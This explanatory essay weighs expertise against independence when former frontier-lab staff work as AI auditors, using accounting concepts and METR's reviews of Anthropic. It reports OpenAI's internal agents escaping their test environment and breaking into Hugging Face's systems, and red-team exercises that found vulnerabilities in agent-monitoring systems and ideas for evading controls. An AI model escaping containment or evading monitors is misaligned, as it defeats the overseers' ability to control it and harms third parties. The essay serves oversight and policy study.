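# Hiring former frontier-lab staff as AI auditors: expertise and independence

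## What do expertise and independence mean for an AI auditor?

Frontier labs are the handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI models. Each lab makes claims about the safety of its own work, such as that it has tested a new model for dangerous abilities, that outsiders would struggle to steal the model, or that the AI agents its staff use cannot break out of the environment meant to hold them. An AI auditor is an outside person or organisation that checks such claims, and the practices behind them, partly using non-public information. Many of these organisations call themselves evaluators.

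Auditors need people who understand how a lab builds and runs its models, and many of those people have worked at one. Former staff bring inside knowledge to an audit, but they may also have friends at the lab, own its stock or bear some responsibility for the systems under review. Accountants have argued about a version of this problem for decades, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

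### What the auditor examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives an auditor two tasks. The auditor verifies the lab's safety and security claims, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, such as the lab's own policies, applicable law and industry best practice. Both tasks require non-public information, including the model's internals, the training process, how the lab allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The audit covers the whole company because a model that is never released to customers can still cause harm from inside the lab.

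Most outside scrutiny has been much more limited than that. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators have typically tested models through an API, which lets software send a model questions and receive its answers. Sometimes the lab gives them a version it has not yet released, or one without the usual refusals. These tests can show that a model is able to help with a cyberattack, but not what the lab would do about it.

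Suppose a lab claims that an automated monitor watches its internal AI agents and raises an alarm when one misbehaves. Someone testing the model from outside does not interact with that monitor. An auditor would want to know how much of the agents' activity it covers, whether it reliably flags harmful actions, and whether anybody reads the alarms and acts on them. To find out, the auditor would need logs, conversations with staff and a fair amount of time.

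An embedded assessment is an audit in which outsiders work inside the lab, usually in its offices, with access similar to that of its employees. Auditors can also work remotely, from documents and interviews. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, even on site the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they gave a substantial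 part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that reflect how much an auditor has to take on trust. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information from the lab, while at the highest the auditor could rule out serious deception by the lab. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the two highest not yet feasible. Auditors therefore still accept much of what a lab tells them, and someone on the team has to judge which statements to believe.

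### Finding a problem and reporting it

In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined the quality of an audit as the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. For an AI audit, read "a safety problem at the lab" in place of the accounting breach. Written out:

P(discovered and reported) = P(discovered) × P(reported, given discovery)

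Expertise and independence multiply, so strength in one cannot make up for a complete lack of the other. An audit report is useless to its reader if the auditor is highly skilled but hides every finding, or is scrupulous but never finds anything.

Expertise mainly raises the chance that an auditor will find problems. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, described a strict requirement to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* He said the audit team has to mirror the development team role for role, and that any role without a counterpart among the auditors goes unaudited. Chiodo also thinks that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors chiefly need access to people. Auditors also need expertise to know whom to ask and what to ask them.

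An AI auditor needs more than technical skill, though. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance services, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attack scenarios, while assurance professionals have experience examining governance, internal controls and the evidence for them. Neither background qualifies a person to assess everything. A former lab engineer might know how a training run goes wrong but never have tested internal controls as accountants define them.

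DeAngelo measured an auditor's independence from a client by the probability that the auditor would report a breach after finding it. Auditors face pressure when a finding is unwelcome. Desai describes an evaluator who identifies a serious vulnerability in a model, after which the developer disputes it or pushes to narrow the scope of the work. An auditor who owns stock in the lab, or is fond of the people there, has a reason to give in.

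Expertise mainly affects what an auditor finds, and independence mainly affects what the auditor reports, but each influences both. An auditor who trusts the lab's staff too readily may stop looking early and miss problems. An auditor who only half understands a system will find it hard to stand by a finding when the lab's engineers fluently explain why it isn't a problem, and may leave it out of the report.

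In a hypothetical case, an auditor with no lab background finds 30 of every 100 serious problems and reports 95 percent of those, so about 28 reach the reader. A former lab employee finds 60 but reports only 80 percent of them, so 48 reach the reader. Despite the bias, the former employee is the better auditor as long as he or she reports more than about 47 percent of the problems found. If old loyalties lower that rate to 40 percent, only 24 problems reach the reader and the outsider is the better choice. The true values for AI audits are unknown, and much of the disagreement about hiring lab staff comes from different guesses about them. The arithmetic also treats all problems alike, but a biased auditor probably doesn't omit findings at random and could well leave out those that most embarrass former colleagues.

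### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants use "independence" in two senses. Auditors are independent in fact when ties to the company do not affect their judgement. The International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants calls this independence of mind. Auditors are independent in appearance when a reasonable outsider who knows the relevant facts would see no reason to doubt that judgement. A general distrust of auditors therefore doesn't count against them.

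An auditor's actual independence can differ from how independent they appear. A former safety researcher who has sold all their shares and cut all ties with their old employer might judge it fairly, and readers of the audit might still wonder whether they did. An auditor with no prior connection to a lab might also lose independence on the job, which their CV wouldn't show. Chiodo fears this for embedded auditors, who get a badge and a desk and enjoy Friday drinks with the staff, until the staff "become almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

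The appearance of independence matters because the people who rely on an audit cannot watch it happen, even though independence in fact decides whether the findings come out. DeAngelo's definition concerns the probability that the market assigns. *A Framework for Audit Quality*, from the IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, likewise starts from the premise that an audit fulfils its purpose only if users have confidence that the auditor worked to a suitable standard. Rules on independence therefore deal largely with things an outsider can check, such as dates of employment and shareholdings. A public dispute about AI evaluators in September 2026 concerned ties of this kind.

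The accountants' code names five threats to independence. Applied to a frontier lab, they are:

- Self-interest: the auditor stands to gain or lose from the result, for instance by holding the lab's shares.
- Self-review: the auditor judges work that he or she did at the lab, or was responsible for.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship with people at the lab makes the auditor too trusting.
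- Advocacy: the auditor has promoted the lab's position in public and can no longer weigh it coolly.
- Intimidation: someone puts pressure on the auditor, say by threatening a lawsuit or the end of the contract.

One person can face several of these threats at once. Suppose an engineer designed a lab's monitoring system, kept the lab's stock, and still has lunch with the team that now runs the system. Selling the stock would address self-interest but not self-review or familiarity. Organisations face the same threats. Desai gives the case of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and later evaluates them, which is self-review even if different employees do the two jobs.

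### Which way people move

The term "revolving door" covers two different moves between auditors and the companies they audit. In a client-to-auditor move, someone leaves a company to join a body that audits it, as when a lab researcher takes a job at an evaluator. In an auditor-to-client move, someone leaves an auditor to join a company it audits.

When an auditor goes to work for a client, the remaining auditors have to deal with a former colleague who knows their methods and whom they may be inclined to believe. Auditors who hope for a similar job also have a reason to be agreeable to the client while they are still auditing it. When someone moves from the client to the auditor, the audit team includes a person who may be reviewing their own past work or old friends, but who also knows a great deal about the client.

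Most research on financial auditors concerns moves from auditor to client. Lab staff who become AI auditors move in the opposite direction, so the findings do not automatically apply to them. Brundage and colleagues call for cooling-off periods in both directions, which would require a person who changes sides to wait a set time before taking certain roles.

### Why the staffing question is pressing

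On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies agreed to set up internal controls, engage an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

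The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies set some for themselves at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, 28 days after the meeting. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

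The auditors' purpose has also become less clear. In September their task was to assess whether a company's controls worked. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". That may just be loose drafting. But established assurance firms already know how to test a company's controls, while monitoring the safety of a frontier model takes people who can study the model itself. Former lab staff look most attractive for this second job.

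The White House's safety accord with major AI developers is voluntary, as are the promises by the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI to host embedded assessments. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

Section 10(d) of Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to independently audit their compliance with that section. Charnock and colleagues count the law among regulatory requirements for outside evaluation. Much of the auditor's work is checking the developer's conduct against written requirements.

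The European Union combines binding law with a voluntary code. The EU AI Act is binding, and developers can choose to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which offers them a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit, in Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety and security chapter, to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, so they have to find evaluators who are both qualified and independent.

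Expertise and independence may be scarce among AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues rank expanding the pool of audit providers quickly, without losing quality, among the field's most urgent challenges, and former lab employees are obvious recruits. It is unclear whether they would count as independent under the accord. Desai objects that the signatories never defined who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm would probably gain from stricter definitions, but the omission still has practical consequences. On Desai's reading, a company could keep its promise even if the lead auditor, who is responsible for the audit's scope, conclusions and report, had left the company a month earlier.

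## How closely are today's AI auditors tied to the labs?

Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, previously worked at two frontier labs. According to her METR biography, she studied how to forecast progress in deep learning with DeepMind's chief scientist. At OpenAI, she helped develop safety targets and tested code-writing models for misalignment (aims their developers did not intend). In 2022, she started METR's forerunner, ARC Evals, with Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, as interviewer Tim Scarfe recounts in *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. ARC Evals became a separate nonprofit called METR in December 2023.

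### Counting former lab staff

The rest of METR's staff are harder to trace because its staff page, which listed 27 technical staff on 22 November 2026, gives names and job titles but no work histories. A search for their biographies found at least three who came from a frontier lab. Joe Benton worked on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where his interests included evaluating models' alignment and monitoring their written reasoning, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Josh Engels was a research scientist on Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team, according to his MATS profile. Tom Cunningham worked on OpenAI's economic research team, where he co-wrote research on how people use ChatGPT, according to METR's biography of him.

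Another four have biographies that list no job at a frontier lab: Megan Kinniment, Paarth Shah and Pip Arnott, on METR's website, and Lucas Sato, on The Org, a directory of company staff. Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and his forum profile (ryan_greenblatt) still listed him as its chief scientist in June 2026. That leaves 19 people unaccounted for.

Three out of 27 is 11 percent, but that is a minimum, and the true share could be several times higher. The list also omits Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote a METR review in October. A version that METR had online on 24 November has only 25 technical staff and omits Benton and one other person. They may have left, or the site may have been showing an older list.

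METR also recruits from outside the labs. In its account of hiring between March and June 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions researchers from leading PhD programmes, contractors who became full-time employees, and operations and policy staff, and doesn't mention the labs.

AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier labs, is also tied to a lab through its founder. Its founder, Miles Brundage, is the lead author of the auditing framework with four assurance levels. He spent seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser and left in October 2024. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that AVERI was raising money for 14 staff but gives no one else's work history. Brundage told Kahn that AVERI is a think tank and does not want to conduct audits itself. It does want to help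 set the standards for them.

Governments have hired from the labs too. Around the start of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute described its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, as the former leader of OpenAI's governance team. It said its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and a research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Christiano headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

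Public biographies are too incomplete for a count at these institutes, at Redwood, or at Apollo Research, a London evaluator. One critic of the evaluators says that a couple of Apollo's staff had worked at OpenAI and that one person left Apollo for Google DeepMind, but gives no names.

People also leave evaluators for labs, so even an evaluator that never hired from a lab would have staff who might want to work at one. William Saunders went from OpenAI's alignment team to METR, which now lists Saunders as former technical staff. Saunders seems to have then joined Anthropic, which would mean moving from a client to an auditor and back to a client. Kahn notes that the few people with both the technical and governance knowledge to audit AI often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit.

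Greenblatt's move raises a different difficulty. Anyone who doubted METR's work at OpenAI would have trouble getting a detached second opinion from Redwood. The two organizations investigated the Hugging Face incident together in the summer. In October they reported on another joint project, described in METR's *Updates*, in which one employee from each spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents.

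Former lab staff may also dislike the lab they left. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 after growing frustrated there, amid accusations that the company was suppressing economic research about AI's harms. An auditor with that history might be too hard on OpenAI. A count of former employees doesn't distinguish people who left in anger from those still friendly with their old team.

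### Who may donate

METR's rule on lab employees' money differs from AVERI's. METR does not accept donations made by frontier-company employees or at their direction. It says it has never taken funding from AI companies, but it does use a significant amount of free model access from them. The rule's wording does not mention former employees, so one who still holds stock could apparently donate.

AVERI has accepted donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier labs. Brundage defended this to Kahn, calling the donors "people who know where the bodies are buried" and saying they would love to see more accountability. That may well be true, since someone who expects an audit to embarrass their employer has little to gain from funding a campaign to require one.

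But employees of a lab often own part of it, and an organisation that depends on their donations has a reason to care what they think. AVERI does not conduct audits, so the risk lies in its work on standards, which could determine how much a lab has to show its auditors.

### The dispute of September 2026

By mid-September 2026 the labs expected to need outside evaluators soon, and several kinds of organisation hoped to do the work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported on 18 September that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too closely tied to the top AI companies. The accord requiring external auditors followed 11 days later.

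Critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to the companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported research on AI risk. Curi gives two examples of ties to companies. Benton had recently left Anthropic to join METR, and one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

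METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. If that is right, the investigator was not judging a company that her husband helped to oversee. But outsiders can't tell from the reply when Christiano and OpenAI began to discuss the seat, and the investigation had taken place only that July and August. Christiano also had ties to METR before he joined the board, since he helped to start its forerunner. None of this is evidence that the investigator went easy on OpenAI, so the problem is how independent the investigation appears.

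The point about funding doesn't address the concern about Benton's move, which was about personal ties. Benton had just left Anthropic's alignment research team, and METR was reviewing Anthropic's report on misalignment that autumn. If he had worked on the review, he would have been judging recent colleagues and possibly his own work. But the review METR published on 20 October lists Jurkovic, Tim Hua and Barnes as its contributors, not Benton, so the conflict doesn't seem to have arisen, at least for that review.

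AI companies and safety officials defended the evaluators in general, telling Curi that the AI research community has always been small and close-knit and that frontier-lab employees are well suited to evaluate what models can do. This argument explains why ties are common but doesn't show that they are harmless, and the companies have an interest in making it because it favours auditors they already know. METR's hiring also weakens the argument a little. If an evaluator can fill many of its technical jobs with PhD graduates and its own contractors, it needs some people with lab experience but perhaps not many, and it has some choice about which audits those people work on.

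The officials' complaint about auditors' ties to the labs is inconsistent with the White House's own preference for industry self-policing, which would have the labs check themselves. An official defended that preference to Curi by saying that the companies have the most expertise. One could reply that hidden ties do more damage in an auditor, because readers discount what a company says about its own products but trust an independent auditor. That is a reasonable argument for disclosing ties, but it doesn't support self-policing.

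The other candidates also had ties or interests. Elon Musk, who runs one of the labs, suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, which would leave each lab's safety to be judged by its competitors. A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack. Booz Allen is a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations look only at performance and fail to measure, for example, how often models create software vulnerabilities. He may be right, but his company is also selling an alternative to those evaluations.

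### A shared movement

Some critics, including people inside the AI safety field, worry less about evaluators' former employers than about the movement evaluators share with many lab staff. One of them grants that a few senior people from industry can be good for an evaluator, but objects to evaluators and lab staff having the same friends, the same ideas about which dangers matter, and careers that could lead to either side. Auditors with friends at a lab have to defend a harsh report to them, and auditors who think like the lab's safety team may test for the dangers that team worries about and miss the ones it misses.

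Counting former lab employees misses ties through the effective altruism movement. Kinniment is counted above as unconnected because, according to her biography, she never worked at a frontier lab. But her earlier employers include the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which were both close to effective altruism, so the movement's critics would probably count her as connected. METR could keep Benton off audits of Anthropic, but recusal can't resolve a tie to effective altruism because the movement is interested in every lab.

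One weakness of the argument is that it infers bias from who people know. Friends and former housemates often disagree, and an evaluator's decisions are better evidence of bias than its staff's social ties. The direction of any bias is also unclear. People who joined the movement because they fear an AI catastrophe have a reason to report danger, perhaps more than the evidence supports, while an evaluator with too many friends at the labs would be expected to report too little. Critics who make both complaints about METR are predicting opposite errors, which might partly cancel out in a given audit or affect different findings.

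Established assurance firms offer a way to avoid both problems. Desai argues that their profession has spent decades developing standards for competence, independence and quality control in financial reporting, cybersecurity and privacy. Assessors should disclose relevant commercial relationships before work begins, apply defined criteria, submit to independent quality review and be accredited where appropriate. These rules would also help Desai's own firm, Schellman, compete with a nonprofit like METR.

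The proposal still has merit, because an outsider can check whether a firm followed such rules. But it doesn't free these firms from their existing ties. Desai cites as an example of progress a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC, an AI insurance company. The offering pairs a standard examination of a company's controls with AIUC's own certification for AI agents. AIUC is also one of AVERI's donors. Brundage told Kahn that the insurer sees auditing as a valuable way to check compliance with the standards it is writing.

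### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic during 2026 vary in how critical they are, whereas we would expect them all to be gentle if close ties had made METR reluctant to criticise labs. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work, and thought the report generally represented its evidence clearly.

The review in May was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development (R&D) in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the answers gave little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing,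 and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating it completely.

METR added that, on the original report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A second version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which anticipated changes Anthropic planned to make, still found the argument inadequate.

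METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, from August, under different conditions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped METR from publishing it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions. That is somewhat reassuring, but a right of veto can still affect a review that the company never vetoes if the reviewers write with it in mind.

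METR saw a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and a lot of other non-public data when it reviewed the section on automated R&D, which was published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

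Part of the disagreement was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company had told the public that AI was doing so significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but it left out how close Anthropic's estimate was to two.

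On the same day, METR published its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Readers could not check much of the basis for this judgment because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

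An auditor's background matters most in a case like this, where the evidence is ambiguous and secret. Readers can't check for a biased reading themselves, so they depend on the judgement of the few people who saw the evidence.

### What METR says about its relationships with the labs

In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the final publication, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the pilot's design and the judgement calls METR made during it.

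METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers would not have known if a company had left because it disliked where the assessment was heading. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

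Each of these choices has an innocent explanation, and an auditor should leave out claims it cannot defend. But in DeAngelo's terms, they lower the chance that an auditor reports what it finds, and METR itself attributes them to its need for the companies' cooperation. METR would need that cooperation even if none of its staff had ever worked at a lab. An accounting firm or university team that relied on voluntary access would face the same pressure. METR's statement is therefore good evidence that access affects independence, but weak evidence about the effect of hiring former lab staff.

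### Why the reviews cannot settle the question

The reviews of May and November count against the crudest version of the charge, that evaluators with lab ties will approve whatever a lab writes. They can't show much more, because readers see only the problems that METR reported. If a team publishes five serious criticisms, its report would look the same whether it had found only those five or had found eight and dropped the three that would most upset its friends at the lab.

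It is also impossible to tell what another team would have found. Anyone careful with data could have noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Noticing that the argument ignored partial automation probably took some understanding of how AI research works, but many people at METR who have that understanding may never have worked at a lab. A team of outsiders might have missed the second problem or pressed harder on the conclusion. In both reviews of the R&D sections, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning or its account of the evidence but still agreed that the risk at the time was low. A fair evaluator would do this if the risk was in fact low, and so would an evaluator that was willing to criticise a lab's arguments but not its main conclusion.

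The unfavourable reviews are of Anthropic, but METR's Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. If loyalty to a former employer affects auditors, it should show when they review that employer, so harsh reviews of a competitor are not evidence against such loyalty.

In a better test, two teams would get the same files and the same access to staff, but only one team would include former employees of the lab. Each team would write its findings before seeing the other's, and a third party would then check which problems were real. One comparison would prove little because the teams would also differ in talent, so a lab would have to agree to several. Labs that redact most of the key evidence from a single audit may be reluctant to show it to two teams.

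## What does a former lab employee know that an outsider does not?

Former frontier-lab staff know things they could hardly have learned elsewhere, mostly about how the company runs. The case for hiring them as auditors rests on this knowledge, because many people who have never worked at a frontier lab can also train a language model, attack one or read the code around it. People can learn those skills at universities and smaller AI companies.

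A few jobs, such as supervising a training run at the largest scale, barely exist outside the labs, because only a handful of companies have ever paid for such a run. If an audit team has to mirror the development team, as Chiodo told Krywko, it will probably have to recruit someone with that experience from one of those companies.

### What people learn on the job

Monitoring is more complicated than it looks from outside. Charnock and colleagues explain that running the most capable monitors on everything an AI agent does is very expensive, so labs often apply cheap monitors broadly and keep the strong ones for riskier activity. Someone has to decide which activity gets which monitor. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 percent of traffic, but the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face incident.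 (OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to tests of that kind.) An outsider might have checked whether the 0.1 percent figure was right, while someone who had run evaluations at a lab would be more likely to ask what counted as traffic and whether that included test runs.

Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one part of a system and draws a conclusion about the whole. People who have worked on the other parts are less likely to make that mistake.

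Any auditor can ask for incident logs, records of deployment decisions, evaluation transcripts and board minutes, but a former employee may also know of records an outsider has never heard of, and know which obvious ones don't exist. After OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, an independent investigation looked into the allegations behind the removal. It never produced a written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker article. An outsider might request that report first and wait for it, while a former employee might ask who heard the investigators' conclusions. In an ordinary safety audit, a former employee might ask which tests a team began before the last release and then dropped, and who still has the results.

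Former staff also know how release decisions get made. A lab's policy can set out who approves a release and on what evidence, but it won't record how rushed those people were. David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning in the autumn of 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his complaint that the sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, which he blames on the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. If Robinson is right, an auditor who compared OpenAI's conduct with its written policies could have found full compliance and missed the problem. A former employee would ask whether the company set the launch date before the test results arrived, and when a bad result last changed a launch date.

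A lab can also fail to keep a public promise. In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working to prevent AI from disempowering or killing humanity. Tech Brew reports that The New Yorker found the team got only 1 or 2 percent. An outsider checking such a pledge would probably ask to see the budget, while a former researcher might ask how long the safety team waited for machines last month and who was allowed to take them away.

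A former employee may also know which safety claims a lab's own staff doubt. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking technical staff whether they expect current alignment techniques to remain reliable over the next three, six and twelve months. Any auditor can ask that, and it's a good question, but a former employee could ask something more pointed, such as which sentence of the last safety report people argued about longest and who wanted it removed. Charnock and colleagues also warn that employees could censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. Someone who used to work at the lab has a better chance of noticing that staff have stopped discussing a topic openly.

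### Indirect evidence

No study compares audits by former lab staff with audits by other people, and there are few audits to compare because embedded assessments only began in March 2026. The evidence that inside knowledge matters is therefore indirect.

Charnock and colleagues think that reviewing whether today's alignment techniques will still work on more capable models may require expertise "comparable to that of senior alignment researchers", but they don't test this claim. People can also acquire that expertise without working at a lab, and some senior alignment researchers work at universities or at nonprofits such as Redwood. Still, labs don't publish everything they know about aligning their largest models, so people who have done that work will know things that others can only guess.

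METR's embedded assessment at Anthropic in March provides something closer to data. David Rein, the METR researcher who carried it out, wrote that many of the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring were easy to guess, but that many were "highly non-obvious without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure" (METR, 2026). So knowledge of the company was essential for some findings, but a capable outsider could have made the others. Charnock and colleagues quote only from the second half of Rein's sentence, to show why evaluators need deep access.

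Rein also tested AI models' judgement by asking them to tell apart 16 good and 16 bad ideas he had collected for getting around Anthropic's controls. The best model was right 59 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. A human researcher who specialises in monitoring and control got about 90 percent on a random 12 of the questions. METR concluded more broadly that Anthropic's agents at the time knew very little about how its safeguards might work, and that this limited what they could have done to subvert them.

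The comparison involves only one person and 12 questions, and METR doesn't say whether that person had ever worked at Anthropic. General expertise in monitoring, rather than local knowledge, might explain the whole gap.

### Access as a substitute for hiring

Rein is the best argument that an auditor doesn't need to be a former employee of the lab. He doesn't appear to have worked at Anthropic before the assessment. He had been an early employee of Cohere, a Toronto AI startup, where he helped train large language models, and had done alignment research at New York University. He also created GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions that the labs use to measure their models, according to *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. He had a lot of general skill, including some experience of how a company builds models, but had to learn Anthropic's own systems on the job.

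It took him three weeks to do that and write a 26-page report on his findings. Anthropic gave him substantial access to its systems and made staff available to answer questions throughout. In July and August he did much the same at OpenAI with Adam Kaufman of Redwood. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that they had access to the company's code, monitor configuration and internal documentation. They interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers, found more new vulnerabilities, and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. Neither exercise seems to have depended on a former employee of the lab.

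Both projects depended heavily on current employees, however. Rein's inside knowledge came from the people he interviewed, so the quality of the audit depended on their answers. An engineer who answers every question honestly may still not mention something that nobody asked about, and a former colleague is better placed to notice the omission. No former Anthropic employee repeated the audit, so nobody can tell what Rein missed. Both projects also concentrated on monitoring systems, which an auditor can test directly by attacking them. Release decisions can't be tested that way, and three weeks of access might teach an outsider much less about how a lab makes them.

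Access seems to matter more to an auditor than lab experience. Barnes had worked at two frontier labs, neither of them Anthropic, when she and two METR colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, but they had only the report to go on. Jurkovic and colleagues point out that they lacked the access Anthropic has since announced for evaluators, and they expect different terms in future. A former Anthropic researcher would have had the same problem, since nobody can check from memory a log that the lab created after they left. Inside knowledge also goes out of date, probably quickly at the current pace of AI development.

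Former staff are likely to help most when access is short, since a head start of a few days would hardly matter over a year of continuous access. Semafor reports that the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to deal with roughly 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), plus more than 70,000 messages and files. They had planned on two days at OpenAI but needed six, partly to clarify questions and deal with limitations in earlier versions of their report. They had to ask how OpenAI had put its datasets together, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts. Someone who already knew how OpenAI recorded its agents' work might have requested that set at the start.

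Outside evaluators are getting longer access to labs. In October Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company hopes evaluators will come to understand its systems as well as it does. It asks them to be expert in assessing what frontier models can do and in how such assessments go wrong, which people can learn outside a lab. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture's evaluators are to observe models during training, follow decisions about their release and talk to employees. If this works, outsiders will learn on the job much of what former staff already know.

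Access won't help people who can't interpret what they see. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise matters alongside access. But an audit team could get some of that expertise by interviewing former lab staff, without putting them in charge of anything.

### What carries over between labs

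A former Anthropic employee knows some things about frontier labs in general and others about Anthropic alone. The general knowledge should be useful at any lab, and includes how a large training run tends to go wrong, why a team might exempt its own experiments from monitoring, and how people behave in the week before a launch. The knowledge specific to Anthropic includes which system stores the logs, what the monitors can't detect, and which manager has the final word.

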